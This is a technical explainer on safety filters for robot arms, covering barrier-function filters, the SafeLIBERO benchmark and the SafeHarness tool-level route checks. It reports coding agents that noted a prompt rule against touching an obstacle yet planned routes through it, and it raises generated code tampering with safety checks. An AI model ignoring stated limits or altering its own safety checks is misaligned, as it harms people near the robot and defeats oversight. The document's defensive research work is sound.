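A filter prevents only the hazards its limits cover. Suppose a generated cost function rewards an arm for pressing a sponge firmly while it cleans, and the filter limits the arm's speed and keeps the gripper inside a workspace. The arm reaches a glass shelf at 0.05 m/s and keeps pushing until its target position is 2 cm behind the surface. If the arm and shelf together have a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per meter, the arm presses with 200 newtons, which could break the glass. The filter's log looks normal because the arm stayed within every limit.

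Incomplete limits can also cause ordinary collisions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built AEGIS, a barrier-function filter for robot arms controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. AEGIS works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to be in the way.
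2. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure its shape.
3. The software encloses the object in an ellipsoid and uses another ellipsoid for the gripper.
4. The filter changes the policy's commands as little as possible to keep the two ellipsoids apart.

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, which adds a household object as an obstacle to 16 simulated tasks. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle near the target and one with it in the arm's path. In 50 attempts at each version, AEGIS raised the share of attempts without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked obstacles into the objects it needed. The filter took 0.356 milliseconds per step.

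Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper won't hit the obstacle, yet nearly a third of the attempts included a collision. The proof assumes that the software has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper, but the vision system sometimes picked the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. One processing step discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's center, which removes stray points but can also remove part of the object. The filter also constrains only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can hit something while h stays positive.

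Adding the missing objects and arm links to the filter deals with known gaps. Limiting quantities common to many accidents, such as contact force, joint torque and kinetic energy, helps prevent harm that nobody has listed. A force limit of 50 newtons would stop the arm in the shelf example after half a centimeter, even if the filter had no model of the shelf. Engineers can also run each new objective in simulation and record all contacts, forces and moved objects, including those without a limit. If the new cost function produces much larger forces than the old one, the engineers know which limit to add.

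### When the limit is only an instruction

An instruction such as "don't touch the bottle" in a model's prompt is the weakest form of limit, because nothing enforces it. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of limit by giving coding agents the 32 SafeLIBERO tasks with a prompt that forbade touching the obstacle. They ran each task with 10 random seeds and counted an attempt as a collision if the obstacle moved more than 1 mm.

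With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a library of stored skills, the agent completed 50.0% of the tasks but avoided collisions in only 34.4% of attempts. It mentioned the obstacle in its reasoning but often chose a route straight through it. With the same skills, the older GPT-5.5 completed 56.2% of the tasks and avoided collisions in 43.8% of attempts, so a stronger model didn't solve the problem.

The stored skills seem to have been part of the cause. When the obstacle was near the target, adding them raised GPT-6 Astra's task success from 36.9% to 56.9% but lowered collision avoidance from 50.6% to 19.4%. The agent had learned the skills in scenes without obstacles and reused them unchanged. Some of the drop is less worrying, because the agent failed more often without the skills, and an agent that fails early may never get near the obstacle.

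SafeHarness moves the limit out of the prompt and into the tools that plan and execute each motion. A segmentation model draws boxes around the target and the obstacle, and the agent proposes a route as a series of points. A check outside the language model rejects the route if the gripper, or an object it carries, would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. The agent must then plan again. The same check runs on each segment before the arm moves, and the agent plans a new route if the arm gets stuck.

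A separate rule covers grasping and releasing, since the gripper can't stay far from an obstacle next to its target. If the obstacle is within 2 cm of where the gripper will be, the gripper approaches from the far side or turns so its fingers open alongside the obstacle.

| GPT-6 Astra with stored skills | Task success | Collision avoidance | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
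| With the contact rule | 56.9% | 49.4% | 39.4% |
| With the route check | 74.4% | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| With both (SafeHarness) | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

With SafeHarness, the same agent's task success was 31.2 percentage points higher and its collision avoidance 57.5 points higher than without it. This is strong evidence for checking a limit in software instead of relying on the prompt, because the model, skills and tasks were the same. Xu and colleagues also tested a real arm with GPT-5.5, where collision avoidance rose from 45.0% to 82.5%, but over only two tasks with 20 trials each.

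The obstacle still moved in 26 of the 320 simulated attempts. Xu and colleagues call the route check a "limited guarantee" because it tests only whether the route meets the obstacle's box, and the cameras measure the scene only approximately. The check covers the gripper and its load but not the rest of the arm. In two-part tasks, the second part can reuse the box from the first, which would be out of date if the obstacle had moved. A trained policy that never learned to avoid obstacles carries out the final contact. The 1 mm criterion could also miss an arm pressing hard against a heavy or fixed object without moving it.

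The design also protects more against forgetting than against tampering. The obstacle's box is stored outside the model's conversation, so it can't get lost among hundreds of earlier messages. To withstand generated code as well, the check and its data would need the same protections as a safety filter.

### Can a filter find a better route?

Xu and colleagues argue that a filter like AEGIS can block an unsafe motion but can't choose another route or another side to grasp from. This is largely true of a filter that checks one command at a time. Suppose a policy sends the gripper straight toward a round bottle. The closest permitted command slows the gripper and eventually stops it, because the policy's command includes no sideways motion to take it around the bottle. If the commanded motion is slightly off-center, the same filter may let the gripper slide past.

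The results are less clear than the argument. SafeHarness beat AEGIS by 13.7 points in task success and 23.0 in collision avoidance, but the comparison uses AEGIS's published results, which came from tests with a different underlying policy and no coding agent. Hu and colleagues also stopped most AEGIS attempts after 300 steps and the longest tasks after 550, whereas Xu and colleagues allowed SafeHarness 900. SafeHarness's successful attempts took about 400 steps on average, so many of them might have counted as failures under the shorter limits.

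Xu and colleagues support their claim with the longest tasks, where adding AEGIS lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues explain such failures differently. They say the filter pushes the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high ones, and the policy can't recover. When they limited the arm to movements without rotation, AEGIS raised success on the same tasks from 35.8% to 43.8%. In the Goal tasks, where the arm could rotate, AEGIS raised success from 60.0% to 82.8% and shortened the average attempt. A filter can therefore do more than halt the arm, even though it doesn't plan.

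Another approach applies the limits while the policy generates its movements, instead of correcting them afterwards. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) compares this approach with AEGIS on SafeLIBERO. In the eight versions of the Object tasks, the approach avoided more collisions than AEGIS in four and fewer in the other four. Its average collision avoidance rate was higher, at 84% against 75%, but it took about 50% more steps.

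A robot with a coding agent should have both a planner and a filter. The planner can find a way around an obstacle, so the filter intervenes less often, and the filter can still react if a bottle tips into the arm's path.

### Should the policy train with the filter active?

When engineers train a policy with a generated reward, they can include the safety filter in the simulation or add it only on the real robot. If they add it only on the real robot, the policy may keep outputting commands that the filter changes, which can make the robot jerk back and forth. Including the filter in training can help the policy learn to make better use of the commands the filter allows.

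Oh and colleagues prove that training with the filter need not reduce performance in the long run. Their proof assumes a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. Any safe policy then behaves the same with or without the filter, so the best policy in the filtered simulation is as good as the best safe policy overall. The result also requires the robot to use the same filter after training.

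Real filters are usually stricter. In the wall example, the filter limits the robot to 1.0 m/s at 1.5 m from the wall, although its brakes could stop it from 1.5 m/s in 0.56 m, well before the line. A policy trained with this filter can't learn to use the extra speed, but the filter would also block that speed on the real robot.

The proof also assumes that the reward depends on the action the robot carries out. If a generated reward function uses the requested action instead, it will keep rewarding requests for 2.0 m/s while the filter allows only 1.0 m/s. The simulation should therefore pass only the filtered action to the reward function.

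In the touchdown game, the policies that Wu and colleagues trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games. Adding the same filter afterwards to policies trained without it made them up to 22.4 points safer, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points, and none won more than 53.5%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to frequent interventions, though they don't report an intervention rate. In a version with an attacker and a defender, the added filter cut the average win rate of one group of policies from 68.1% to 46.0% and made them no safer. These policies had trained in games that ended at the first violation.

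Training with the filter can also make a policy depend on it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this with their drone, which had a maximum score of 250. In the runs with the filter, they subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of each correction, the difference between the requested and the filtered command.

| How the policy trained | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
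|---|---|---|
| Without the filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| With the filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| With the filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 |
| With the filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 |
| With the filter, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small correction penalty, the policy relied on the filter to fly properly and failed almost completely without it. A penalty of 10 removed this dependence, barely lowered the score and made the drone's movements smoother. But every policy in the study, including those with the largest penalties, broke limits without the filter. An older method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) also penalizes actions that the safety mechanism overrides. Its performance is limited by how often the mechanism would override the best possible policy, which is another reason to avoid an unnecessarily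 strict filter.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, propose removing the filter after training. They argue that humanoids have little computing power to spare and that noisy sensors make a filter less reliable. During training in simulation, they filter the policy's actions and add a reward for staying well within the limits, so that the policy itself learns to act safely. Their humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

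Their experiments show that a policy can learn safer behavior from a filter, but that behavior can fail in situations that didn't occur in training. Removing the filter is especially risky with generated rewards, because each new reward function produces a policy that behaves differently. The drone results suggest that it is better to train with the filter and a correction penalty, then keep the filter on the robot. If the generated reward outweighs the correction penalty, the robot may move less smoothly, but the filter still enforces the limit.

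Before deployment, engineers can check whether the policy depends on the filter by running it in simulation with and without the filter and recording how often and how strongly the filter changes the policy's commands. A sharp rise in corrections after a new reward function would be a reason to reject the policy even if its score had improved. Engineers should copy settings from the robot's approved file to the training copy of the filter, never the reverse.
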